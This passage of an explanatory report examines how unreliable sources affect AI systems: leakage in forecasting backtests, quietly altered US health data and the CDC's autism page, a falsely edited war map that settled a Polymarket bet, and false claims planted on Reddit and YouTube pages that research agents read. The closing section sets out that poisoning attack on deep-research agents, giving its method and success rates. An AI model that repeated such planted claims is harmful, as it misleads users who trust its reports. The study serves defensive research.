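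FutureSearch's search tool runs a live Google search and then drops every page outside its stored collection, so the order of the results can change even though the stored text cannot. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* that pages made prominent by later events can rise to the top, and that the same query can give different results on different days. FutureSearch's developers acknowledge this possible leak of later information.

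Wang and colleagues avoid this in their own benchmark, FABench, by ranking pages using only the stored collection. The collection contains about 20 million news pages that a web crawler saved before 1 July 2026, and the last version of each relevant Wikipedia article before that date. They use the date the crawler saved each news page, so a false date on the page does no harm.

*FutureSim* (2026) describes a test that replays the news day by day. Agents can open articles published up to the simulated date, and the developers switch off web search and download commands.

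*HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) used Reddit instead of news. Its archive holds 18.3 million posts and comments from January 2024 to January 2026, and later edits on the live site do not affect it. Whenever a model requests a post or comment, the software checks that it was posted before the cutoff. Access to the archive improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine models tested. The largest relative improvement was from 0.234 to 0.179.

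The choice of questions probably makes that result look better than it should. Ye and colleagues kept only Polymarket bets where Reddit posts from before the close strongly supported the side that won. They wanted questions that the archive could help answer, but a real forecaster cannot know in advance which questions those are. Wang and colleagues make the same criticism.

Even on these questions, reading Reddit sometimes made forecasts worse. Many of the entertainment questions asked whether a song would reach number one. Most songs do not, and models without the archive usually predicted no. Models that searched it found posts from excited fans and gave the wrong answer instead.

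FABench gives better evidence that search helps even without leaks. It did not select questions by whether the archive supported the right answer, although it acknowledges that some were written with the outcomes visible. Searching the archive alone improved the results of all eight models tested, and on average gave about four fifths of the gain from searching both the archive and the live web. The failure of clean pages to help gpt-oss-120b may therefore be due more to that model, or to those 93 questions, than to search in general.

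A stored collection is still limited to what someone chose to save. FABench's archive did less well on technology, health and culture, where the useful evidence was often on company or regulator websites that the news crawler had missed. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) raises a similar objection to stored collections and describes a system that filters the live web instead.

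### Filtering the live web

Murphy (2026) combined four filters in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*. The search engine applied its date filter, and a language model then read each result and discarded any that contained information from after the cutoff date. Data tools, such as the one for share prices, returned nothing from after the cutoff. The software also blocked web addresses that might show a question's official outcome.

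Murphy then had a different language model check 2,272 search results. It found 341 leaks, of which the language-model filter had caught 320. The other 21 made up 1.5% of the 1,377 results that reached the forecaster, but they were spread over 14 of the 76 questions that used web search, or nearly one in five.

The filter also discarded 577 clean results, about 30% of the clean ones. One was a general page about the weather in Dijon, which the filter rejected because it mentioned June 2025. The checking model made mistakes too, so the 1.5% is approximate.

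*OracleProto* (2026) reports a similar rate. A model flagged 137 of 10,000 filtered results (1.37%) as leaks. Human reviewers confirmed all 137 and found no leaks in a sample of 1,000 of the others. The leak rate among those others could still be up to about 0.3%, or roughly 30 more leaks.

Even a perfect filter would distort the test. Suppose an article from March predicted that peace talks would fail, and in June its publisher rewrote it to report a signed treaty. The filter would correctly remove the article, but a forecaster in March could have read the original and might have believed it. Paleka and colleagues warn that removing such pages can make a forecaster look better than it is, because it is never tested on the misleading version.

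The information a filter is given also affects what it withholds. Agentic Time Machine's filter receives both the question and the correct answer. According to Wang and colleagues, it once withheld a genuine prediction of award nominations, published two days before the announcement, because the prediction matched the outcome. FABench's reviewer receives neither and judges only whether the text was public by the cutoff. It withheld 16.0% of 302,561 pages. When the researchers had the model repeat 3,087 reviews with more effort, it found leaks in only 14 pages (0.5%) that it had passed before.

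### Leaks without a web page

A backtest can reveal an answer even if the model reads nothing. Paleka and colleagues imagine someone in 2021 asking whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so a researcher running a backtest in 2025 could have included the question only if the answer was already no. A model could infer this from the date of the test. They found this kind of flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known forecasting set.

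The model may also remember the outcome from training, which storing web pages does not prevent. Researchers try to avoid this by asking only about events after the model's stated training cutoff, but those cutoffs are not exact. Liptay and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data runs to January 2026, appeared to use later knowledge on their October 2025 questions.

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, try to correct scores for leakage. They show that the usual check, whether a model does better on events from before its training cutoff than on later ones, is misleading. They gave five leading models only questions decided after their cutoffs, which the models could not have memorised, and four still did significantly better on the earlier questions. A model legitimately knows more about the period just after its training ends than about the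 more distant future.

Zhang and Stadie need outside information to separate memory from this effect. They can look for a sudden jump in error exactly at a known training cutoff, since ordinary knowledge should fade gradually, or compare the model with a similar one that cannot have seen the answers. If their assumptions hold, the comparison gives an estimate of the inflation, which they add back to the measured error. Among the recent models they tested on forecasting, they found a clear jump only for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but their tests could have missed smaller effects.

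They also show why a faint memory matters. Suppose a model would honestly give 40% to an event that then happened, for a Brier score of 0.36. If a partial memory moves its forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the score falls to 0.09. Half the movement has removed three quarters of the error:

reduction in score = honest score × w × (2 − w)

Here w, which ranges from 0 to 1, is how far the forecast moves towards the truth. The same arithmetic applies when a hint on a web page moves the forecast.

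Zhang and Stadie's correction does not cover such hints, because it assumes the model does not search. Researchers can look for these hints by running the same forecaster on filtered live pages and on archived ones. In FABench, all eight models did slightly better with filtered live pages, by 0.3 to 1.5 points on a 100-point version of the Brier score. The hints could explain some of that difference, but so could useful pages that the archive lacked.

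## US government health data and advice changed at the source

Forecasting researchers store web pages because publishers may change them later, and the stored copies can also reveal what changed. For *Data manipulation within the US Federal Government* (The Lancet, 2025), Janet Freilich, a law professor at Boston University, and Aaron Kesselheim, a professor of medicine at Harvard, used stored copies to check health data from US federal agencies. Many developers would treat this data as ground truth.

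### Renamed columns in federal datasets

US law requires federal agencies to keep lists of their datasets, with a title and description for each. *Government health datasets were altered without documentation, Lancet study shows* (2025), in The Journalist's Resource, reports that the two researchers took entries covering 20 January to 25 March 2025 from the lists of the Department of Health and Human Services, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency. They used Microsoft Word's comparison tool to check each entry against an archived copy from the Internet Archive, a non-profit library of old web pages.

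Mather (2025) quotes the main results in *July 3 Article in the Lancet*, a post on a forum for users of federal data. Agencies had substantially altered 114 (49%) of the 232 datasets, and in 106 of those they had replaced "gender" with "sex". In 99 of the 114, there was no log entry or other sign of the change. The changes were to categories or column headers in 89 datasets and to descriptions, such as tags and introductions, in the other 25.

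One of the altered datasets covers veterans' use of health care in 2021. The Department of Veterans Affairs published it in 2022 and did not change it until 5 March 2025, when it renamed the "gender" column "sex" and made the same replacement in the title and description. On 1 May the dataset's change log was still empty.

The agencies did not explain the changes. Freilich and Kesselheim suggest that the agencies may have been following a presidential directive against "gender ideology". The timing fits, since the directive dates from 20 January and the share of changes rose from 4% in late January to 72% in March.

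The study compared only words, so it cannot show whether any agency altered its numbers. Many federal datasets also had no archived copy to compare, so the 49% may not hold for federal data in general.

In 28 of the altered datasets, about a quarter, changing "gender" to "sex" made the labels more consistent, because the agency had used "gender" for data that it also labelled "sex". Other edits changed the meaning. The question "Are PTSD clinical trials gender diverse?" became "Do PTSD clinical trials include men and women?", and a trial with no non-binary participants could get a different answer to each. In four datasets, "social determinants of health" became "non medical factors", so a keyword search for the older phrase might no longer find them.

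A renamed column can break an automated analysis even when every number stays the same. Suppose a program reads two yearly files of clinic visits, each listing 500 visits by women and 500 by men, and the agency renames "gender" to "sex" in the newer file only. If the program looks for a "gender" column in the newer file, it will probably stop with an error that somebody notices. But if it first stacks the files and matches columns by name, the combined table will have both a "gender" and a "sex" column, each half empty. Counting women in the "gender" column will then give 500 visits instead of 1,000, and a chart by year will show visits by women falling from 500 to zero.

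An AI agent that writes its own code might notice the zero and merge the two columns. Merging would be correct if the agency had changed only the label, but if it had also started asking patients a different question, the merged column would mix answers to two different questions. Without a log entry, the agent could not easily tell which had happened.

The analysis can also run without errors and still give a wrong result. Researchers generally use "sex" for biological characteristics and "gender" for social roles and identity. Suppose 1,000 people in a survey gave their gender as "woman", including 20 transgender women, and the agency later renamed the column "sex". An assistant that used the column to estimate how many respondents need cervical cancer screening would mistakenly count those 20 and miss transgender men who need it. This error would usually be small in a survey of the general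 population, but it could invalidate the result of a study of transgender health.

### The CDC page on vaccines and autism

In November 2025, the CDC rewrote its conclusion on whether vaccines cause autism. Its website had stated that "no links have been found between any vaccine ingredients and Autism spectrum disorder", according to *CDC website is changed to include false claim about autism and vaccines* (CBS News). *CDC Changes Webpage To Say Vaccines May Cause Autism, Revising Prior Language* (Slashdot) quotes the new text from a Wall Street Journal report. In it, the CDC called the statement "vaccines do not cause autism" "not an evidence-based claim", arguing that research had not ruled out infant vaccines as a cause. It also said health authorities had ignored studies supporting a link.

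The CDC made the change so quietly that news organisations gave different dates for it. Scientific American's *CDC Vaccine Website Promotes Antiscience Claims of Autism Ties* dated it to Wednesday 19 November, while CBS News dated it to Thursday 20 November.

The leadership of the Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees the CDC, authorized the change. CDC officials told CBS News that political appointees at the department had written the new text and told an employee in the acting CDC director's office to post it. The CDC had previously consulted its own experts on vaccines and developmental disorders before changing the page. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, later said he had ordered the change himself.

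Andrew Nixon, the department's communications director, called the new text a "common-sense update" in line with "gold standard science". He argued that studies had not definitively ruled out a link and that public health agencies had dismissed research suggesting possible biological mechanisms.

Since 1998, researchers in seven countries have looked for a link between vaccines and autism in more than 40 high-quality studies of over 5.6 million people, and have found none. A 2019 study of more than 657,000 children found no link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. The theory that this vaccine causes autism goes back to a fraudulent 1998 study, since retracted. No study can rule out every possible effect; it can show only that any effect is too small for it to detect. But if the CDC had to rule out every possible effect, it could not state that bread does not cause autism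 either, and the evidence on vaccines leaves very little room for a link. *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reported in August 2026 that Kennedy's own research had yet to produce evidence of one.

*Words matter*, from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, describes an experiment published in the journal Science with 2,989 US adults. Some read the old CDC text, some read the new text, and a control group read neither. Those who read the new text judged vaccines to be riskier and trusted the CDC less. The effect was similar whatever their politics.

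A chatbot that repeated the new text accurately could presumably have a similar effect, although the experiment did not test that. KFF's *AI in Health Care Moves Toward More Autonomous Roles* (2026) cites research suggesting that people may place more trust in conversational AI and can become more willing to share a false claim when it is attributed to an authoritative source. A chatbot answer that links to the CDC would combine a conversational format with an authoritative source.

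### How chatbots might handle the page

The CDC's rewrite replaced correct guidance with incorrect guidance, whereas the usual problem is outdated text, such as an old legal guide to *Chevron*, that a model should ignore in favor of newer text. The model's training data probably contains the correct answer to the CDC's error many times, which may protect it. But in Ahmed and colleagues' tests, one contradicting document was often enough to overturn a correct medical answer.

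The layout of the page makes the result harder to predict. The CDC kept the heading "Vaccines do not cause autism" but added an asterisk. A note at the bottom explains that the heading remains because of an agreement with Bill Cassidy, a Republican senator and physician who had backed Kennedy's appointment. Passage selection might separate the heading from the text that contradicts it, and could easily leave out the note. If one system gets the heading and another gets the text, they could give opposite answers while citing the same page.

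A small test from October 2026 suggests that ChatGPT still gives correct answers about the measles vaccine. *CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions* (Ross, 2026) describes how a behavioural economics centre at the University of Pennsylvania questioned the chatbot during a measles outbreak in the state. ChatGPT strongly recommended vaccination and cited the CDC's advice to give two doses, at 12–15 months and 4–6 years. It also answered that the best available evidence shows the vaccine does not cause autism.

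The testers then tried to get help refusing the vaccine. When they asked what to tell a doctor to support that decision, ChatGPT suggested bringing the child's medical history and offered to go through the evidence behind each concern. When they asked for key papers on the vaccine's health risks, it said it would separate papers on real side effects from retracted ones, but it listed no papers.

This was an informal test of one chatbot. ChatGPT may have read the CDC's autism page and rejected the claim, or it may never have opened the page, and Ross does not report which. The test therefore does not show how general chatbots treat the rewritten page. Researchers could adapt the experiment in Science to find out, by asking several chatbots the same questions after giving them the old text, the new text or neither.

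### America.gov

The US government's own AI assistant has less to compare the CDC's page with than a general chatbot, which can weigh it against other websites. The White House launched the assistant, America.gov, on 29 September 2026 as a single place to ask about federal services. *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (Stan, 2026) reports that the assistant draws on about 29,000 government websites and runs on Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok. The General Services Administration, which manages government property and technology, operates America.gov.

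The site promises "simple answers only from official government sources". Scribner (2026), in *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website*, also quotes a White House press release that promised an "up-to-date answer" to any question. The rewritten CDC page is official and up to date, so an assistant could repeat its claim about autism without breaking either promise.

In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder (2026), a physician and CBS News correspondent, reported that the chatbot got some things right and others wrong when asked 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects. Gounder also pointed out that its health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs. On the day of the launch, Kennedy told a summit that AI could give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country".

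On other subjects, official sources led the site to contradict the president. Associated Press reporters tested the chatbot on launch day and described the results in *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (2026), carried by ABC News. The chatbot answered that official sources do not show that widespread fraud changed the result of the 2020 election. It also attributed recent global warming largely to human greenhouse-gas emissions, which fits the evidence, although Trump has called climate change a "hoax". Restricting an assistant to official sources therefore does not automatically make it repeat the government's political line. Its answers depend on what each agency's pages contain at the time, and many pages still contained sound information.

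The government can also change what the public is told without editing those pages, because the operator of an official assistant can withhold answers that its official sources support. While Trump was still speaking at the launch, the site began declining questions about the 2020 election as "political". It gave the same response when reporters asked whether Trump had been impeached or convicted of felony charges, both matters of public record. Someone had presumably changed the chatbot's instructions or added a filter.

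### Approved sites and recent dates

A government page is the best possible source for many of the questions people bring to America.gov, because the government decides the answer. For example, the State Department sets the passport fee, so no outside expert knows the fee better than the department does, though the page may be out of date or contain a typo.

The CDC decides which vaccine doses it recommends, so its website is a good source for those recommendations even if its page on autism is unreliable. The agency can only report what researchers have found about whether vaccines cause autism, and its report can be wrong. ChatGPT's answers in Ross's test followed this distinction between recommendations and research findings, whether or not the model had read the autism page. A domain whitelist, a list of sites that a system may use, cannot make the distinction because it approves whole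 sites.

Whitelists keep out a lot of bad information. A stranger can add a false sentence to a Reddit thread in a minute, but cannot normally edit the CDC's website. This protection matters because chatbots are not good at rejecting invented medical claims. In a January 2026 Lancet study described by the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the most reliable chatbot accepted more than 10% of fabricated claims and the worst accepted more than half, although companies have since updated many of those models. Consumer Reports advises people to tell a chatbot to rely only on major medical institutions, government websites and reputable journals. This is good advice for someone who would otherwise get an answer based on random web pages.

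Official sources are also more accountable than anonymous Reddit users. Reporters quickly found out how the CDC page had changed, Kennedy took responsibility for it, and Cassidy publicly called any statement linking childhood vaccines to autism "wrong". But despite the criticism, the new text was still on the site when CIDRAP reported on the experiment in 2026. A parent who reads a chatbot's summary of the page may never hear about the dispute.

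A whitelist relies on the publisher continuing to work as it did when somebody approved it. A developer who approved the CDC's website in 2024 had good reason to trust it, because the agency's specialists reviewed changes to the autism page. In 2025, political appointees bypassed those specialists, but the whitelist would still have let the page through because its web address stayed the same. A digital signature would not have helped either, because the agency did publish the text.

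Consumer Reports and Scribner both suggest another common safeguard, checking a chatbot's answer against the sources it links to. Users who do this will notice if the chatbot misread a page. But if it accurately repeated a false claim from the CDC's website, they will find the same claim there and may become more convinced of it.

Freshness checks make this error more likely. Suppose a system uses Ahmed and colleagues' re-ranker, which weighs similarity and recency equally, on a collection that covers 2015 to 2025. The collection includes the rewritten CDC page and the 2019 study of 657,000 children, each with a similarity of 0.9. The study scores 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.65 and the CDC page scores 0.45 + 0.50 = 0.95, so the system would put the false claim first because it is newer.

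An archived copy would show that the CDC had changed the page, but a system that rejected every change would miss real advances, such as the later guidance that narrowed the use of beta-blockers after heart attacks. The system would need to check the reason for each change. When doctors reverse their advice, they can normally point to new trials or a new review of the evidence. Nixon's statement cited no new study that had found a link. An assistant could look for such a study before accepting a reversal, although this would take more searching and considerable judgement.

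Comparing the page with independent sources is probably a better safeguard. The Journalist's Resource reports that Freilich and Kesselheim want independent archives and international alternatives to US government data. An assistant could compare the CDC's page with advice from the American Academy of Pediatrics or another country's health agency. The number of sources matters less than who controls them. America.gov draws on thousands of sites, but the CDC and the National Institutes of Health both answer to Kennedy. On 20 November 2025, other federal health pages still had their earlier information about autism and vaccines, so a wide search that day could have exposed the conflict, but the same department could have changed those pages too.

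Even an assistant limited to a strict whitelist of government sites could find the original studies through PubMed, which is a US government service. The developer would have to tell the model to give large studies more weight than an agency's summary of them. Simply presenting both sides would not be enough, because a parent could reasonably conclude that scientists are evenly divided.

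## The edited war map that settled a bet

The US health department defended its rewritten page on autism and kept it online. By contrast, when someone made a false change to a map of the war in Ukraine in November 2025, the map's publisher disowned the change within about a day, but a betting site had already paid out based on it.

There is no evidence that an AI system caused any of this. People settled the bet by following a written rule that treated a live source as ground truth, as many AI pipelines do. The rule's text is public, so its design faults are easy to trace.

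### A Russian advance that disappeared

Bettors on the prediction market Polymarket buy Yes or No tokens. Each token pays $1 if it wins and nothing if it loses. One contract asked whether Russia would capture a street intersection in Myrnohrad, a town in eastern Ukraine, by the end of 15 November 2025. The contract was to be settled using the online map of the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank that tracks the front line.

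Few traders expected a Yes. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout*, some stood to profit by up to 33,000%, which means they had paid about 0.3 cents per token. Then the map showed the intersection under Russian control, although nothing else indicated an advance there. The contract paid out on Yes, and by the next morning the advance was gone from the map.

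Most reports say $1.3 million was wagered. Struct, a site that displays Polymarket trading data, lists only $289,000 and 576 traders for the 15 November contract. The larger figure may combine contracts with different deadlines, since Struct's *Will Russia capture Myrnohard by October 31* shows Polymarket had also run an earlier contract on the same intersection. Both figures are trading volumes, which count a token again each time someone resells it. Neither measures the winners' profit, although the headline of Nasha Niva's *Institute for the Study of War Employee Edited Combat Map* (2025) treats the $1.3 million as profit.

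On 17 November, the Institute for the Study of War acknowledged an "unauthorized and unapproved edit" and apologised to readers in its *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025). It dated the edit to the night of 15–16 November, US Eastern time, and said staff had removed it before normal work began on the 16th.

404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* gives an earlier time, reporting that the advance was on the map just before 10:48 UTC on 15 November (5:48 a.m. in Washington), about 18 hours before the deadline. Kyiv Post's *A War Turned Into a Global Casino* cites 404 Media but puts the edit only minutes before the bet was due to end. The blockchain record of when someone proposed a Yes result could help settle when the edit was made, because any proposal based on the false advance must have come after the edit.

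It is also unclear who made the edit and why. On 18 November, the institute removed a geospatial researcher's name from its map credits and its website. An unnamed source told Responsible Statecraft that the institute had fired the person, but the institute did not confirm this or say whether it had investigated. Militarnyi's *In November, an ISW Analyst Manipulated the Situation in Myrnohrad* asserts in its headline that the analyst meant to rig bets, but the article says nobody knows whether the employee's actions were related to the betting. The timing is suspicious, but nobody has publicly shown that the editor placed a bet or took money from someone who did.

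Some traders are also suspicious of an earlier change to the map. On 29 October, shortly before another contract settled, the institute's map showed Russia holding a railway in the city of Kupiansk, while two rival maps did not. The discrepancy is weak evidence of fraud, because careful mapmakers often disagree about a moving front line.

### The contract as a specification

A contract's rules work much like the specification for a program: they define which source to read, when to read it and what to do if it is missing. The rules that mattered here, as Struct reproduces them, were these:

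| Rule | Effect on the Myrnohrad bet |
|---|---|
| Red shading on any part of the intersection by 11:59 p.m. Eastern time on 15 November means Yes | A brief false reading was enough |
| Any later loss of control is irrelevant | Removing the shading could not turn Yes back into No |
| A second map, DeepStateMap, may be used if the institute's map is unavailable | The institute's map was online, so the rules did not call for a second opinion |
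| Temporary glitches or errors in the map do not count | This could have blocked the payout if someone had established the error in time |

Struct lists a contract on the capture of the whole town by 30 November that has the same fallback and glitch exception. Polymarket therefore appears to have reused a template for the wording.

The contract relied on a single source, so one person who could edit the map could decide the outcome. This is a weakness even if the source is excellent. A digital signature on the map would not have fixed the problem, because an insider's edit could also carry a valid signature.

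The contract also resolved to Yes if the map shaded the intersection red at any moment before the deadline, even if the shading was later removed. This is reasonable for a real battle, because an army that takes a crossroads and loses it a day later did capture it, but the rule also counts a mistaken shading as a capture. The same false shading could also satisfy any other open contract on the intersection with a later deadline. Struct's *Will Russia capture Myrnohrad by November 21* shows Yes trading at 99.9 cents too, though a real advance during the following week could explain that price.

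The institute warns that its map does not show the battlefield in real time and that staff may revise any change made during the working day. The contract still treated the map as a final record.

The fallback applied only if the first map was unavailable, but the greater danger was that the map would be wrong. Software often has the same flaw. A program may switch to a backup when a website returns an error, but accept any page that loads, even if its contents are implausible.

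### Why the dispute process did not stop the payout

To catch wrong results, Polymarket uses UMA, a system in which holders of a cryptocurrency token settle disputes. Someone proposes an outcome and puts up a bond, typically $750. If nobody disputes the proposal within two hours, it stands. According to Polymarket, a dispute leads to a new proposal, and a second dispute sends the question to a vote of token holders. The whole process then takes four to six days.

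UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025), published a week before the Myrnohrad deadline, explains that Polymarket could restrict proposals in a given market to 177 approved accounts. Anyone could still file a dispute. To join the list, an account needed at least five proposals and 95% accuracy over six months. These requirements keep out careless proposers, but not someone who accurately reports what a false map shows.

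The market paid out before the edit disappeared, so there was no time for a token vote. A vote would still have been under way when the institute disowned the edit on 17 November, and voters would have had good grounds to choose No. The result became final within hours, and Polymarket's *How Do Markets Resolve?* explains that nobody can challenge a proposal once the system has accepted it.

A trader who checked the proposal would have opened the institute's map and found the intersection shaded red. A parent who checks a chatbot's answer against the CDC page it cites faces the same problem. To dispute the result, the trader had to risk $750 on the map being wrong before the institute had admitted the error. The trader could have cited the exception for glitches, but the contract did not define a glitch or assign anyone to look for one.

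A vote might not have helped either. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a March 2025 market, with about $7 million in trading, on whether Ukraine would agree to a US mineral deal before April. Someone proposed Yes before any qualifying agreement existed, and the system accepted the proposal even though others challenged it. The paper proposes a second review after the vote, with penalties for voters who back a wrong answer. It would also require voters to put up enough money that rigging the vote would cost more than it could earn.

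These measures protect the vote, but the Myrnohrad error was in the evidence that voters would have consulted. In the design that Liu and colleagues propose, a result also stands if nobody challenges it, so an undisputed false map could still trigger a payout. Raising the amount at stake does not make the map harder to corrupt, because that depends on who can edit it and how closely colleagues check the changes.

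### Three possible repairs

**A waiting period** would require the shading to last before it counts. Polymarket has adopted this fix. Nasha Niva reported in December 2025 that, after the scandal, shading in Myrnohrad would count only if it stayed on the map through the next full daily update. Struct's *Will Russia enter Myrne by...?* shows the same condition in a later contract. If the institute skips a day, the shading has to last until the next finalised map.

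This would have stopped the payout on the institute's timeline, because staff removed the edit before the next day's work began. If 404 Media's time is right, the advance appeared at 5:48 a.m. on the 15th and stayed on the map throughout a working day until the next morning, so it might have counted as surviving an update.

*When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026) describes the same condition in a clarification to a contract with a deadline of 31 August 2025 on Kostyantynivka, another Ukrainian city. If the clarification was in force by then, Polymarket had the remedy before the Myrnohrad case but did not apply it there. However, Polymarket may have added the clarification later, for other deadlines on the same page.

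A waiting period delays accurate updates too. Traders who were right about a real advance cannot use their money elsewhere while they wait to be paid. An AI assistant that waited a day before accepting changes to a page would report a genuine drug recall a day late. Waiting also works only if someone re-examines the source, because a small false edit that nobody at the institute noticed would outlast any waiting period.

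The institute now adds a note to its map while edits are under way and another when the day's changes are final. Waiting for the second note would keep out unfinished work, but might not stop an edit like this one. Someone could add a false advance after the day's work was over and leave the "finalized" note in place.

**Requiring two maps to agree** would probably have stopped the payout at either reported hour. A second team had no apparent reason to show an advance that no evidence supported, and an attacker would have needed access to both maps.

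Requiring the maps to agree would also delay or block some true results, because maps often differ for legitimate reasons. In Kupiansk, the rule would have prevented a Yes whether the institute was wrong or just quicker than its rivals. Anyone able to keep an advance off one map could also block a correct payout. And two maps can share a mistake if both teams rely on the same video or army report.

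The mapmakers have also objected. In November 2025, a separate tool for Polymarket traders added DeepState's map. Meduza's *Ukrainian war-tracking project DeepState accuses crypto prediction platform Polymarket* (2025) reports that DeepState protested that it had never authorised a betting service to use its data, and that the tool's makers apologised and removed the map. The Institute for the Study of War's *Fair Use and Attribution Policy* (2026) now forbids the use of its maps for speculative markets. A publisher that never agreed to settle bets has no duty to warn traders about a mistake or to keep its map stable for them.

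**A correction window** would let Polymarket announce a provisional result and reverse it if the source proved wrong within a set time. A 24-hour window starting at the deadline would have included the removal of the edit on 16 November but not the institute's statement on the 17th. A 48-hour window would have included both.

The removal alone didn't show whether the result should change, because the map would have looked the same if Russian troops had taken the intersection and then retreated. Under the contract, a retreat should leave the result at Yes, while a mapping error should change it to No. Only the statement showed which had happened. A correction window therefore depends on the publisher explaining its changes, and many publishers don't.

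Polymarket would also have to hold the winnings until the window closed, since it could hardly recover money that people had already withdrawn. This fix would therefore be as slow for honest winners as a waiting period of the same length. The fix would also give losing traders a reason to press the publisher for a correction, whether or not one was due.

The waiting period is probably the best place to start for a contract like this one, because it is simple and needs no second publisher. Large bets could justify also requiring a second map.

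### False answers for AI forecasters

Researchers use settled markets as answer keys when they test AI forecasting systems. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses Polymarket questions partly because their resolution is "independent of any judge, curator, or evaluator". But the Myrnohrad market's resolution depended on a map that a small team curated by hand.

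*Forecast-Dojo* (2026) presents an environment for testing and training AI forecasters, which labels each market by its final price. A market is labeled Yes if its final Yes price is at least 99 cents and No if that price is 1 cent or less. The Myrnohrad contract's last listed trades were above 99 cents, so the rule would label it Yes. The environment also filters out markets with too little trading, but a heavily traded market can still be settled incorrectly.

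Suppose one forecaster had given the capture a 1% chance and another had given it 60%. If the outcome is correctly labeled No, their Brier scores are 0.0001 and 0.36, and the first forecaster wins. If it is falsely labeled Yes, the scores are 0.98 and 0.16, so the worse forecast gets the better score. A model trained on the false label would also learn to give such captures a higher chance.

One false label hardly matters in a large collection, such as the 3,427 settled bets from which Ye and colleagues selected their questions, but it matters more when one answer is rare. Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models*, used 65 Polymarket contracts on territory in Ukraine, of which only three settled as Yes. If one of those three were false, a third of the positive cases would be wrong. For most of their comparisons, they used market prices instead of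 final outcomes, which reduces the problem, although a false map can move prices too.

Whether the label is false also depends on how the prompt words the question. If the prompt includes the full rules, Yes is arguably correct, because the intersection did turn red on the map before the deadline and the only dispute is whether the edit counts as an "error". If the researchers shorten the question to "Will Russia capture the intersection?", the same label is a false statement about the war.

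Researchers can fix their answer keys more easily than Polymarket can reverse a payout. They can wait weeks before finalizing a label, check the market's settlement against later reporting, and correct or drop a question if the source retracts its evidence.

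## False claims planted on pages that research agents read

Whoever added the false advance to the war map needed access to the institute's mapping system. AI systems often read Reddit threads and Wikipedia articles, which people can add to without that kind of access.

Early research on source poisoning assumed that an attacker could write to the document collection behind a RAG system. In *PoisonedRAG* (2025), Zou, Geng and colleagues added a small number of malicious texts to such a collection, and the system then gave their chosen answers to specific questions. Zhang and colleagues, who invented the restaurant Sol Azteca, point out that this access is often unrealistic when a company controls what goes into the collection.

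Advertisers can publish whatever they like on their own websites, but they need AI systems to find it. Generative engine optimization (GEO) means writing online content so that AI systems are more likely to retrieve, summarise or cite it. It is the AI counterpart of search engine optimization, an industry worth more than $80 billion a year. Much of GEO is ordinary marketing. Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) showed that a page's wording and use of evidence can affect whether it appears in AI answers. But most GEO research has started from a fixed set of top search results, so it does not explain how a page gets into them.

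Zhang and colleagues studied an attack that avoids both difficulties. The attacker adds a claim to a page that anyone can edit and that AI systems already read.

### Why different searches lead to the same pages

For many topics, a deep-research agent's searches keep returning the same few editable pages, so a false claim on one of them is less likely to get lost among other sources. Running many searches, whose exact wording nobody can predict, should make the agent harder to fool than a system that looks up a question once, but this overlap in results weakens that protection.

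Zhang and colleagues measured this by putting 176 questions to three open-source research systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. The questions covered 11 topics, including how to cancel Comcast's Xfinity internet service, which antivirus program to buy and which dating apps suit divorced men over 50. All three systems used Google results and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. User-generated content made up 17–23% of the pages the systems retrieved, and more than half of it came from Reddit.

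An attacker would care most about pages that turn up for many questions. The researchers call this recurrence:

recurrence of a page = questions for which the agent retrieved the page ÷ all questions on that topic

Suppose people ask an agent about brunch in Detroit in 11 different ways, and one Reddit thread appears in the results for 8 of them. The thread's recurrence is 8 ÷ 11, or 73%. An attacker can plant a false claim in that thread without knowing how anyone will phrase the question. If the agent repeats the claim in half of the reports it writes after reading the thread, the claim will appear in about 4 of the 11 reports.

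Some real pages recurred even more often than the thread in this example. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions comparing a Roomba with a Dyson vacuum cleaner. STORM found 48 editable pages that came up for at least two of the questions about Comcast. For weight-loss supplements it found only one, probably because health websites dominate those results. STORM and Co-STORM had 37 recurring pages in common, so one edit could affect both systems.

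This overlap comes partly from the test's design, because a language model wrote most of the questions by rephrasing a few starting questions. The researchers also chose topics where community advice is common and manipulation could be profitable. The figures therefore do not apply to web searches in general. They are still relevant to the attack, because many people ask the same question in different words, and a dishonest seller would also choose a profitable topic.

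### What happened when the researchers added false text

To test the attack without misleading real people, the researchers placed software between each agent and its search engine. The software added a sentence of about 13 words promoting an invented product or service only when the search results included a target page.

The table gives the results for one target page per topic.

| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
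|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the agent received the false text | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Reports that cited the altered page | 60.6% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
| Reports that named the invented product | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| Reports that named it, counting only runs in which the agent received the text | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |

Overall, 22–37% of the reports named the invented product. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 38–51%, and describes it as the share of reports that cited the text. The detailed results show that it is the share that named the product, and that it leaves out every run in which the agent never saw the false text. No report named an invented product without having received the text, so the rates fit together simply:

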